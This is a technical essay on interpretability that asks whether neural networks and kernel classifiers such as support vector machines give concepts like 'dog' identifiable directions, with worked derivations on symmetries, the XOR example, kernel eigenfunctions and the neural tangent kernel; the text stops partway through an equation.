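# Whether deep neural networks give concepts identifiable dimensions, compared with kernel classifiers

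## What it means for a concept to have its own dimension

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result. A training algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until most of the outputs are right. Nobody specifies which intermediate quantities the network should compute, so researchers in interpretability (the study of what trained networks compute internally) have to look for them after training. Many of them think the network represents a concept such as "dog" as a direction in the space of its internal numbers.

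Kernel classifiers, an older family of learning methods whose best-known member is the support vector machine, also separate dogs from other things along a direction in a space. In the classic versions, however, someone chooses that space before training, and training does not change it.

### One picture of a dog

When a network that sorts photographs into categories processes a photograph $x$ of a dog, one of its layers might compute 2,048 numbers. This list, $h(x)$, is the photograph's representation at that layer, and it can be thought of as a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. Each axis of the space belongs to one neuron. In the course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Bau (2024) writes neuron $i$ as the vector $e_i$, which has a 1 in place $i$ and 0 everywhere else, so the axes all meet at right angles.

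Any unit vector $u$ defines a direction in the space, and the inner product $u \cdot h(x) = \sum_i u_i h_i(x)$ measures how far the photograph lies in that direction. Most directions combine many neurons. An axis is the special case that uses only one.

A concept here is a property of inputs that people can name and label, such as "contains a dog". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the word more broadly for any distinct and reusable unit of information, including units that people have no description for. An experiment on the concept of a dog requires the narrower sense, because someone has to sort the photographs by whether they contain a dog.

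Three different claims go by the name of "the network has a dimension for dog".

The neuron claim is that one neuron stands for "dog". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one visual feature. In real networks, neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated things.

The direction claim is that some weighted combination of neurons represents "dog". The neuron claim implies the direction claim, since each neuron's axis is a direction, but the direction claim can be true even when the neuron claim is false.

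The identifiability claim adds that the data and the training method determine this direction, so another training run or another search method would recover it. Neither of the other claims implies this, because a network could have a neuron that reliably detects dogs even if no other run or search recovered it.

### Why the axes can be arbitrary

Suppose a layer computes $h = W_1 x$ and the next layer multiplies the result by $W_2$, with nothing in between. Let $R$ be a rotation matrix, so that $R^\top R = I$. Now replace $W_1$ with $RW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2R^\top$. The output becomes

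$$W_2 R^\top R W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x,$$

which is what it was before, for every possible input. The representation, however, has moved from $h$ to $Rh$. If the layer has two neurons and the dog photograph gave $(1, 0)$, a rotation by 45° turns this into roughly $(0.71, 0.71)$. The dog neuron has vanished, and no test of the network's behaviour could reveal the change.

The direction rotates with everything else, and because $(Ru)\cdot(Rh) = u \cdot h$, it gives every photograph the same score as before. In a layer like this, the neuron claim depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, while the direction claim has some content. That content is limited, because any invertible matrix $A$ could replace $R$, with $A^{-1}$ to undo it, and a matrix that stretches or shears the space changes the angles between directions. The function therefore also doesn't determine whether "dog" and "cat" lie at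 right angles.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, carry their representations in a residual stream, a running list of numbers. Each block reads from the stream through one matrix and adds to it through another. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models at 4-bit precision, relies on a theorem by Ashkboos and colleagues that one can rotate this stream, absorb the rotation into the neighbouring weights and leave the output unchanged. Many models divide the representation by its length between blocks, and this step still works after a rotation, which does not change length. LayerNorm, an older normalisation step, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. The known repair is to move that subtraction into the adjacent matrices (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). *Independence Tests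 for Language Models* (2025) proves that a model and its rotated copy give the same outputs on every input, and notes that such a rotation can generally go undetected.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, confirmed that individual coordinates of the residual stream have special significance in trained models, although the symmetry of the function suggests they should have none. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight using that weight's recent gradients and so treats the given coordinates differently from rotated ones. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the effect in a model of 12 million parameters and found that it disappeared with plain stochastic gradient descent, which has no such rescaling.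 The experiment is small, but it suggests that training need not share the symmetries of the function being trained.

### How a nonlinearity breaks the symmetry

The rotation argument holds only if no operation between the two matrices depends on the coordinates. Most layers inside a network have such an operation. A common one is ReLU, which sets each neuron's value to zero if it is negative.

In a layer with two neurons, as before, two inputs reach the ReLU as $(-2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$. The table shows what happens to them in the original layer and in a copy rotated by 45°.

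| Original, before ReLU | Original, after ReLU | Rotated, before ReLU | Rotated, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | (0, 1) | (−2.12, −0.71) | (0, 0) |
| (−2, −1) | (0, 0) | (−0.71, −2.12) | (0, 0) |

The original layer maps the two inputs to different points, but the rotated copy maps both to $(0,0)$. No later matrix can separate them, so the rotation has permanently changed the function.

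Some changes of basis can still be made without changing the network's output. The neurons can be reordered, because a function that acts on each neuron separately gives the same result whether the reordering comes before or after it. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) writes this as $W_2P^\top\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2\sigma(W_1x)$ for any reordering $P$. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) found, for several nonlinearities $\sigma$, all the invertible matrices $A$ for which some matrix $B$ satisfies $\sigma(Ah) = B\sigma(h)$. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, only reorderings and positive rescalings of the neurons do, and with the S-shaped sigmoid function, only reorderings do. They also proved that, up to sign, the axes are the only finite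 set of directions that ReLU's symmetries map to itself.

They tested this on a small image network by scrambling one layer, freezing everything up to it and retraining the rest. Accuracy fell much less after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. In a second experiment, they counted how many neurons of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, matched some labelled concept. Rotating the layer lowered the count in the ordinary network but not in a version without the ReLU at that point. However, that version had far fewer matching neurons to begin with. Even where the nonlinearity makes the axes special, the mathematics doesn't guarantee that a concept such as "dog" will lie along one of them.

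Godfrey and colleagues also took two separately trained networks and joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through an adjustable connecting layer. When this layer could only reorder and rescale neurons, the joined network lost less than 10% in accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried. It lost almost nothing when the connecting layer could be any linear map plus a shift. Separately trained networks therefore resemble each other rather well up to a linear map, but noticeably less well neuron by neuron.

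Networks that compute the same function can also have representations that differ by more than a rotation. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and more neurons than the function requires. Adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, or splitting a neuron into two copies that divide its outgoing weights, leaves the function exactly the same. But it can change the table of inner products $h(x)\cdot h(z)$ between all pairs of inputs, which a rotation would preserve. The change can be so large that two networks computing the same function have nearly uncorrelated tables. Some neurons remain through every such change, up to copying and rescaling, because the function depends on them, while the rest are unnecessary. Theiss and colleagues show that choosing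 the weights of smallest overall size can, under stated conditions, remove the ambiguity.

### Kernels and feature spaces

Suppose that each photograph came down to two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that the dogs were the points inside a circle around the origin. No straight line separates them from the rest. Now send each point to three numbers instead:

$$\varphi(x) = (x_1^2,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2).$$

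In the new space, the circle $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = r^2$ lies on the plane where the first and third coordinates add up to $r^2$, so a linear classifier can separate points inside the circle from points outside it.

The inner product in the new space also has a short formula, $\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(z) = (x\cdot z)^2$, which we can compute directly from $x$ and $z$ without using $\varphi$. A function like this is called a kernel. It scores the similarity of two inputs, and the score equals an inner product in some space, called the feature space. The feature space can be very large. For example, the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x-z\rVert^2/2s^2)$, has an infinite-dimensional feature space, but we can still compute it with this short formula. Here $s$ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance.

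Not every plausible similarity score is a kernel. Godfrey and colleagues first claimed that the largest of the products $x_iz_i$ was one, but withdrew the claim when a reader, Derek Lim, sent a counterexample. The points $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ show why it isn't. Each has similarity 1 with itself, so each would have length 1 in the feature space. The point $(1,1)$ also has similarity 1 with each of the other two, and vectors of length 1 have inner product 1 only if they are equal. All three points would therefore be the same vector in the feature space, but $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have similarity 0 with each other, so no such space exists.

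A kernel classifier compares a new input with the training examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and adds up the weighted similarities:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) + b = w\cdot\varphi(x) + b, \qquad w = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\varphi(x_i).$$

Training chooses the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $b$. The right-hand form shows that the classifier is linear in the feature space, where the score for "dog" is the position along one direction $w$. The direction claim is therefore true of a kernel classifier by construction. The neuron claim hardly makes sense for it, because rotating $\varphi$ leaves all inner products unchanged, so the kernel does not determine any axes.

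A network's final layer is linear in $h(x)$, just as a kernel classifier is linear in $\varphi(x)$, and $h(x)\cdot h(z)$ is itself a kernel. The existence of a separating direction therefore cannot distinguish the two. They differ in that a fixed kernel's feature space is set before training, whereas a network learns its feature space along with the direction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

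Elhage and colleagues popularised the claim that neural networks represent features of the input as directions, now called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 11 new papers with the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. It distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some of them this way.

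Neither the strong claim that every concept has its own direction nor the weak claim that some concepts do tells us whether "dog" has one. One good counterexample refutes the strong claim, and researchers have found several, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak claim is hard to refute, because it could still be true of other concepts even if "dog" had no direction in any network.

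Lee and colleagues propose that a claim of linear representation should name the model, layer, concept and dataset. A concept with labels $y(x)$ then counts as linearly represented if some matrix $W$ and offset $b$ keep the average error of $Wh(x) + b$ as a prediction of $y(x)$, over that dataset, below a stated tolerance. Changing any of these four items can change the answer. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished white stones from black with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the concept was "my stone" or "your stone". GloVe, an early set of word representations, solved 75% of one collection of analogies by adding and subtracting vectors, but under 30% of a larger one.

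They also distinguish forming a representation from using it, which the literature often treats as the same thing. Forming it is the step from the input to $h(x)$, and the test is whether the concept can be read from $h(x)$. Using it is the step from $h(x)$ to the output, and the test is whether the rest of the network depends on the concept. For example, a network trained only to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones may well encode enough about fur and muzzles for a linear classifier to detect dogs, even though erasing that information wouldn't change the network's answers. To establish use, an experimenter has to change the representation and observe the output.

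Barez and colleagues point out that even if a direction steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, it need not be the only direction that does so, or the whole of how the model represents refusal. Similarly, the definition from Lee and colleagues, which concerns reading a concept rather than intervening on it, requires only that a suitable $W$ exist. $W$ need not be unique, and training need not have had anything to do with its existence.

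### Four tests

These distinctions give four tests, which apply to a kernel classifier as well as to a network.

1. *Readable.* A linear classifier, fitted to the representations of some photographs, recognises dogs in photographs that played no part in the fitting. The last condition matters. With 2,048 neurons and 1,000 photographs, a direction that separates the examples almost always exists, even if someone assigns the labels by tossing a coin.

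2. *Learned.* Training put the concept there. The comparison is with the same network before training, with the raw pixels, or with a kernel that someone chose in advance. If "dog" was equally easy to read from those, the direction shows something about the data and the architecture but nothing about what the network learned.

3. *Used.* Moving the representation along the direction changes the output as adding or removing a dog would, and leaves unrelated outputs more or less alone.

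4. *Identifiable.* A second training run from a different random start, or a second method of search, recovers the same direction up to a symmetry that the experimenter has stated. Without the stated symmetry the test is empty. If any invertible map may relate the two spaces, one can match almost any direction to any other, and if none may, a mere reordering of the neurons counts as failure. One way round the difficulty is to compare the scores that the two directions give to the same photographs, since those do not depend on the coordinates of either network.

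## A support vector machine with a fixed kernel

For a support vector machine with a fixed kernel, one can write down the direction for the label exactly, which makes it a good first case for the four tests. The training examples are inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, equal to $+1$ for a dog and $-1$ for anything else. The kernel supplies the feature map $\varphi$, and training looks for a flat boundary $w\cdot\varphi(x)+b=0$ with the dogs on one side and everything else on the other. If there is one such boundary, there are usually infinitely many. The support vector machine takes the one with the widest margin, meaning the widest empty band around it. If we scale $w$ and $b$ so that the nearest examples on the two sides score $+1$ and $-1$, the band is $2/\lVert w\rVert$ wide. The widest margin therefore belongs to the shortest $w$, and the problem becomes

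$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot\varphi(x_i)+b)\ \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

### The direction as a sum of examples

In *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (1998), Burges solves this by attaching a multiplier $\alpha_i\ge 0$ to each constraint:

$$L=\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2-\sum_i\alpha_i\big[y_i\,(w\cdot\varphi(x_i)+b)-1\big].$$

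At the solution, the derivatives with respect to $w$ and $b$ are zero, which gives

$$w=\sum_i\alpha_i\,y_i\,\varphi(x_i),\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i\,y_i=0.$$

This is the formula for $w$ from the previous section, except that each weight is now the product of a non-negative size $\alpha_i$ and the label $y_i$. Geometry also explains why $w$ must be a combination of the $\varphi(x_i)$. A component at right angles to every $\varphi(x_i)$ would make $w$ longer without changing the score of any training example, so the shortest $w$ has no such component.

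Putting the formula back into $L$ leaves a problem in the multipliers alone, which is to maximise

$$\sum_i\alpha_i-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,y_iy_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

The calculation no longer uses the feature map directly. The examples with $\alpha_i>0$ are called support vectors, and they all lie on the edge of the margin. Deleting all the other examples and retraining would give the same boundary. *Support vector networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) introduced a soft-margin version for examples that no boundary separates. It allows violations of the margin but penalizes them with weight $C$. This caps every $\alpha_i$ at $C$ and does not change the formula for $w$.

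One can fairly call $w$ the model's direction for "dog", because a step of a given length changes the score most along $w$ and not at all at right angles to it. However, one usually can't display this direction as a photograph because, as Burges points out, there is in general no input $x$ with $\varphi(x)=w$.

The formula for $w$ includes the labels, so the fit provides a direction only for the labelled concept. Suppose half of the photographs also show grass. The feature space may well have a direction that separates photographs with grass from those without, but training on dog labels does not identify it. To find it, someone would have to label the photographs for grass and train a second machine, with the same $\varphi$ and a different $w$.

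### When the direction is unique

The problem has only one solution $w$ because the squared length $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is strictly convex. If two different vectors were both solutions, they would have equal length, and their midpoint would also satisfy the constraints, because these are linear. But by strict convexity the midpoint would be shorter than either vector, so neither could have been a solution. Every run of any correct solver will therefore find the same $w$.

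*Uniqueness of the SVM Solution* (Burges and Crisp, 1999) showed that all solutions of the soft-margin version also share the same $w$, but the offset $b$ can vary. In their example, two points on a line, at $+1$ and $-1$, have opposite labels. If $C$ is below ½, $b$ can take any value from $-(1-2C)$ to $1-2C$ without changing the objective, while $w$ stays at $2C$. The multipliers can also vary. For the four corners of a square, with the two on the right labelled $+1$, Burges obtains $w=(1,0)$ either from all four corners with weight ¼ or from two of them with weight ½. Neural networks have no such guarantee, because their training can end in different local minima.

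The uniqueness holds only within one feature space, and the same kernel can come from many. The kernel $(x\cdot z)^2$ from the previous section also comes from the map $\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(x_1^2-x_2^2,\ 2x_1x_2,\ x_1^2+x_2^2)$, and from another map into four dimensions. Changing the map changes the coordinates of $w$ but leaves every input's score the same. The stated symmetry for the fourth test is therefore any change of feature space that preserves inner products.

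### Four points and one product

The smallest interesting example is XOR, in which the label says whether two binary inputs agree. The inputs are the four points $(\pm1,\pm1)$, and the label is $y=x_1x_2$. No straight line in the plane separates the two classes. Take the kernel $k(x,z)=(1+x\cdot z)^2$, which is the inner product for

$$\varphi(x)=(1,\ \sqrt2\,x_1,\ \sqrt2\,x_2,\ x_1^2,\ x_2^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2).$$

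The kernel gives each point a similarity of $(1+2)^2=9$ with itself. For two different points, $x\cdot z$ is either $0$ or $-2$, and in both cases $(1+x\cdot z)^2=1$. The table of similarities is therefore

$$K=8I+\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

that is, 8 times the identity matrix plus a matrix of ones. The expression to maximise becomes

$$\sum_i\alpha_i-\tfrac12\Big[8\sum_i\alpha_i^2+\big(\sum_i\alpha_iy_i\big)^2\Big].$$

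The last term is zero because the multipliers must satisfy $\sum_i\alpha_iy_i=0$. The rest is a sum of four separate terms $\alpha_i-4\alpha_i^2$, each largest at $\alpha_i=1/8$. With two positive and two negative labels, these values also satisfy the constraint, so they are the solution.

The direction $w$ is then one eighth of the sum of the $y_i\varphi(x_i)$, which the table adds up coordinate by coordinate.

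| Point | $y$ | $y\cdot1$ | $y\cdot\sqrt2x_1$ | $y\cdot\sqrt2x_2$ | $y\cdot x_1^2$ | $y\cdot x_2^2$ | $y\cdot\sqrt2x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | 1 | √2 | √2 | 1 | 1 | √2 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −√2 | √2 | −1 | −1 | √2 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | √2 | −√2 | −1 | −1 | √2 |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | 1 | −√2 | −√2 | 1 | 1 | √2 |
| Sum | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4√2 |

Five of the six coordinates of $w$ cancel, leaving $w=(0,0,0,0,0,1/\sqrt2)$ and $b=0$, so the classifier computes $f(x)=x_1x_2$. The concept lies on one identifiable coordinate, $\sqrt2\,x_1x_2$.

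This is close to the best case, and it depends on two choices that are not made by training. The first is the choice of $\varphi$, since a rotated version would spread $w$ over several coordinates. The second is the degree of the kernel. A version of the problem in AIMA Exercises has the student map each point by hand to $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$, which puts the answer among the coordinates before fitting. Choosing a kernel of degree two also puts it there, but less visibly. With real images, the names of the coordinates also stop being useful. For images of 16 by 16 pixels and the kernel $(x\cdot z)^4$, Burges counts 183,181,376 coordinates. Each is a product of four pixel values, up to a constant, and is unlikely to represent a concept such as "dog".

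### Every labelling has a direction

The matrix $K=8I+\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ has the eigenvalue 12 once and the eigenvalue 8 three times, so it is invertible. For any labels $y_i$, some choice of weights therefore makes the scores of the four points equal to their labels, even without an offset. The weight on point $i$ is $(y_i-S/12)/8$, where $S$ is the sum of the labels. Four points can be labelled with $\pm1$ in 16 ways, and each labelling has its own direction.

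The margin doesn't single out XOR either. The four images in feature space are all at distance 4 from one another, so they form a regular tetrahedron. Burges proved that, for points arranged this way, the length of $w$, and therefore the margin, depends only on how many labels are positive and how many are negative. The margin is 3.27 for all eight labellings with one odd point out and 2.83 for all six with two of each label, which include both "the two inputs agree" and "the first input is positive".

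The existence of a direction implies little about how the classifier will label new points. Training on every point except $(-1,-1)$, whose label is $+1$, gives $\alpha=1/6$ for $(1,1)$, $\alpha=1/12$ for each of the other two, and $b=-1/3$. The missing point has similarity 1 with all three, so the weighted similarities cancel and its score is $b$, which has the wrong sign. The same thing happens whichever point is left out, and also if the label is "the first input is positive". In every case the classifier fits its training points perfectly and mislabels the new one, though with only four points this is an exaggerated example.

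The Gaussian kernel extends the result to any number of examples, provided that no two of them are identical. A Gaussian is a weighted average of waves, with a positive weight $p(\omega)$ on every frequency $\omega$. For any numbers $c_1,\dots,c_n$ this gives

$$\sum_{j,l}c_jc_l\,k(x_j,x_l)=\int p(\omega)\,\Big|\sum_jc_j\,e^{\mathrm{i}\,\omega\cdot x_j}\Big|^2d\omega .$$

The right-hand side is zero only if the waves cancel at every frequency, and waves from distinct points can do that only if every $c_j$ is zero. The kernel matrix is therefore invertible, and $K\alpha=y$ has a solution for every list of labels $y$. A thousand different photographs can be labelled with two classes in $2^{1000}$ ways, nearly all of them indistinguishable from coin tosses, and a Gaussian kernel provides a separating direction for every one. A direction for "dog" would therefore exist in this feature space even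 if the labels were random, so its existence is not evidence about dogs. A layer with finitely many neurons can separate every labelling only up to a certain number of examples.

The length of the direction does say something. For an exact fit without an offset,

$$\lVert w\rVert^2=y^\top K^{-1}y=\sum_m\frac{(u_m\cdot y)^2}{l_m},$$

where $u_m$ are the unit eigenvectors of $K$ and $l_m$ their eigenvalues. Labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues need only a short $w$. Coin tosses spread evenly over all the eigenvectors, including those with tiny eigenvalues, and need a very long one.

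### What the kernel and the data determine

The eigenvectors of the kernel matrix are the finite-sample version of the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are the functions $\psi_m$ that satisfy

$$\int k(x,z)\,\psi_m(z)\,p(z)\,dz=\eta_m\,\psi_m(x),$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the inputs. Averaging $\psi_m$ over the inputs, weighted by their similarity to $x$, returns $\psi_m(x)$ multiplied by the eigenvalue $\eta_m$. One can arrive at the same functions through the feature space. Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) finds the direction along which the points $\varphi(x)$ vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The position of an input along the $m$-th direction is $\psi_m(x)$, up to scale.

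The kernel and the distribution of inputs determine the eigenfunctions and their order, without any labels. As the sample grows, the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix converge to these eigenfunctions. These directions are therefore the best candidates for what can be identified without labels in a fixed-kernel model.

The dimensions found by kernel PCA are identifiable only up to sign, and only where the eigenvalues differ. In the XOR example, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ all share one eigenvalue. Any three perpendicular mixtures of them would do equally well, so kernel PCA cannot single out $x_1x_2$. Ties like this are normal in symmetric problems. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, consider kernels that don't change when both inputs rotate together, such as the Gaussian, on data with the same symmetry.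 In $D$ dimensions, all $D$ linear functions then have the same eigenvalue, so the data and the kernel determine the space of linear functions but no single direction within it.

Real data break the symmetry, but sometimes only slightly. Braun, Buhmann and Müller (2008), in *On Relevant Dimensions in Kernel Feature Spaces*, note that an eigenvector's stability depends on the gap between its eigenvalue and the neighbouring ones, and that this gap is small where the eigenvalues are small. For the smallest eigenvalues, a computer can find the space that the eigenvectors span but not the individual eigenvectors. So only the leading directions are likely to reappear in a new sample.

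The number of directions needed to approximate the data closely also depends on the kernel. Takhanov (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning*, measures how closely an $n$-dimensional subspace of the feature space can approximate the images of all inputs in a domain. For a wide enough Gaussian kernel on a sphere, the error falls exponentially with $n$, and Takhanov's "effective dimension" is 0, although the feature space has infinitely many dimensions. For the less smooth Laplace kernel, $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-z\rVert)$, on the sphere in $d$-dimensional space, the effective dimension is $2d-2$. Neither number depends on the labels. A Gaussian kernel can still fit labels chosen by coin toss, because it can put enormous weights on directions in which the data hardly vary.

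### How many dimensions a label takes up

Braun and colleagues asked how much of a label lies along the leading eigenvectors. They split each label into a signal, which is the expected label for that input, and noise. They proved that if the kernel can represent the signal in the limit of infinite data, the signal's component along each eigenvector shrinks in proportion to the eigenvalue, up to a small error. The noise typically spreads over all the eigenvectors. When the components of a label are sorted by decreasing eigenvalue, they should therefore start large and then level off at a noise floor. The point where they level off estimates the number of relevant dimensions.

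They tested this on 13 standard classification problems, using Gaussian kernels with a width chosen from 20 candidates. For each problem, they estimated the cut-off, discarded all directions after it and fitted an ordinary least-squares classifier in the remaining directions. They then compared its test error with that of a support vector machine that used the whole feature space.

| Data set | Relevant dimensions (median) | Test error in the reduced space | Test error of the support vector machine |
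|---|---|---|---|
| twonorm | 2 | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| heart | 4 | 16.7% | 16.0% |
| banana | 24 | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| ringnorm | 36 | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| splice | 92 | 13.8% | 10.9% |
| image | 272 | 4.2% | 3.0% |

Braun and colleagues conclude that the reduced space contains all of the relevant information. This seems right for most of the 13 problems, but less so for ringnorm, splice and image, which have the largest number of relevant dimensions. The reduced classifier was clearly worse on these three, so some of the signal probably lies beyond the estimated cut-off.

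Even where the result holds, a label rarely lies along a single leading direction. The "banana" problem has only two input variables and two classes, but its label spreads over about two dozen directions. Braun and colleagues note that one dimension, the signal itself, is always enough if the basis can be chosen freely, but finding that dimension amounts to solving the learning problem. The number of relevant dimensions therefore measures how well the kernel's own directions suit the concept.

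Their most instructive example is the splice data, where the task is to decide whether a stretch of DNA has a splice site in the middle. The data set codes the bases A, C, G and T as 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a Gaussian kernel treats C and G as more similar than A and T, which has no biological basis. When they recoded each base as a separate binary indicator, the estimated number of dimensions fell from 87 to 11 and the test error fell from 12.9% to 7.6%. A kernel designed for DNA sequences needed 29 dimensions but lowered the error to 5.5%, so fewer dimensions did not always mean fewer errors. The concept and its labels were the same throughout, and the number of dimensions changed because a person changed the similarity function.

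The estimated number of relevant dimensions also depends on the amount of data. For the rapidly oscillating function $\sin(35x)$ with a little noise, the two methods gave estimates of 50 and 25 from 100 examples. With 1,000 examples, the estimate was 142, and the normalised test error fell from 43.7% to 2.4%.

### When the label lines up with the kernel

Canatar and colleagues worked out what this alignment means for new inputs. They studied kernel regression, which finds $w$ by minimising squared errors plus a penalty on its length, and derived a formula for its average error on new data. The formula treats each eigenfunction separately. With $n$ examples, the fitted function contains on average a fraction

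$$\frac{n\,\eta_m}{n\,\eta_m+\kappa}$$

of the label's true component along $\psi_m$, where $\kappa$ is a number that all the eigenfunctions share. Suppose that $n\eta_m$ is nine times $\kappa$ for some eigenfunction. The fit then recovers 90% of that component. For an eigenfunction with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller, it recovers about 8%. More data will eventually bring in the second component too, but a label that depends mostly on such components needs a great many examples.

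They use the term "task-model alignment" for how well the label matches the kernel, and measure it by the share of the label's squared size that lies in the first $m$ eigenfunctions. When two concepts are learned from the same inputs with the same kernel, the one with the larger share for every $m$ has lower relative error at every sample size, at least without noise.

In one experiment, Canatar and colleagues used the handwritten digits of MNIST with a kernel derived from a very wide two-layer network. Telling 0 from 1 took fewer examples than telling 8 from 9. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, so they couldn't explain the difference, but the share of the label in the leading eigenfunctions rose faster for 0 and 1. Because the two tasks use different images, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the comparison, and Canatar and colleagues offer this explanation as a heuristic.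 A second experiment, with a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, also found similar eigenvalues and very different alignment. In both experiments the predicted error curves closely matched the measured ones, which matters because the derivation uses an approximation from statistical physics and is not a rigorous proof.

In this theory, components of the label along functions that the kernel cannot express act exactly like noise. Someone who knew only the examples and the kernel could therefore mistake a real concept that doesn't suit the kernel for a badly labelled one. Braun and colleagues make the same point, and suggest trying a range of kernels before concluding that the labels are noisy.

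### The four tests

Whether a concept is readable on new inputs depends on how well it aligns with the kernel. A concept that was not labelled during training may be just as readable as one that was, since both would use the same feature space.

A support vector machine with a fixed kernel fails the second test because training doesn't change its feature space, which therefore contains no more about dogs afterwards than before. In the splice example, the improvement came from people who knew how DNA works. Choosing the kernel's width by its performance on the data is a mild exception, because the labels then influence the feature space, but only through a choice among a handful of candidates.

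The model uses the direction for its own label, but moving a point along that direction can produce one that corresponds to no input. In the XOR example, the point $(1,1)$ has $\sqrt2$ as its last coordinate in feature space. Moving it along $w$ until that coordinate is $-\sqrt2$ changes the score from $+1$ to $-1$ and leaves the other five coordinates unchanged. But no input has $x_1=1$, $x_2=1$ and $x_1x_2=-1$. For an unlabelled concept with a separately fitted unit direction $v$, a step of length $t$ along $v$ changes the dog score by $t\,w\cdot v$. If dogs tend to stand on grass, $w\cdot v$ could be well above zero for "grass" even if the model has no separate direction for it.

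A support vector machine's solution is more identifiable than a deep network's can be expected to be. The examples, the kernel and the penalty parameter $C$ determine a unique $w$, regardless of the solver's random starting point. Kernel regression on the same examples also has a unique solution, but usually a different one, because it penalises every deviation from $\pm1$ and not only violations of the margin. A new sample of photographs would also change $w$, mostly in the components along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues. Without labels, a new sample would recover only the leading eigenfunctions, none of which has to coincide with "dog".

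## A very wide network that behaves like a fixed kernel

Under one common way of scaling the weights, a neural network becomes a kernel machine with a fixed kernel in the limit where every hidden layer is infinitely wide. The network still has neurons and learns by gradient descent, but training changes its hidden representations by a negligible amount relative to their size. So it can learn to label dogs correctly without learning a representation of them.

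### Linearising a network around its starting weights

Collect all the network's weights in one long vector $\theta$, with random starting value $\theta_0$, and write its output as $f(x;\theta)$. For weights close to $\theta_0$,

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, although it can be very nonlinear in the photograph $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ has one coordinate for every weight and plays the part of the feature map $\varphi(x)$. Its inner product is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018):

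$$\Theta(x,z)=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(z).$$

Two photographs are similar under this kernel if a small change to the weights that raises the output for one also raises it for the other.

Suppose training minimises $\tfrac12\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$ in very small steps. The weights then move at the rate $-\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$, and by the chain rule the output for any input $x$ changes at the rate

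$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i\Theta(x,x_i)\,(f(x_i)-y_i).$$

This equation is exact for any differentiable network, as long as one recomputes $\Theta$ whenever the weights change. If $\Theta$ stays constant, we can solve it. Let $K$ be the table of values $\Theta(x_i,x_j)$ on the training examples. The part of the error along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the network fits the kernel's leading directions first. If $K$ is invertible, the training error goes to zero and the network ends up computing

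$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_i\alpha_i\,\Theta(x,x_i),\qquad K\alpha=y-f_0,$$

where $f_0$ is the output before training. This is the exact-fit formula of the previous section, applied to whatever the untrained network got wrong.

### Why each neuron moves less as the width grows

To see when $\Theta$ stays constant, take a network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n c_j\,h_j(x),\qquad h_j(x)=\sigma(a_j\cdot x),$$

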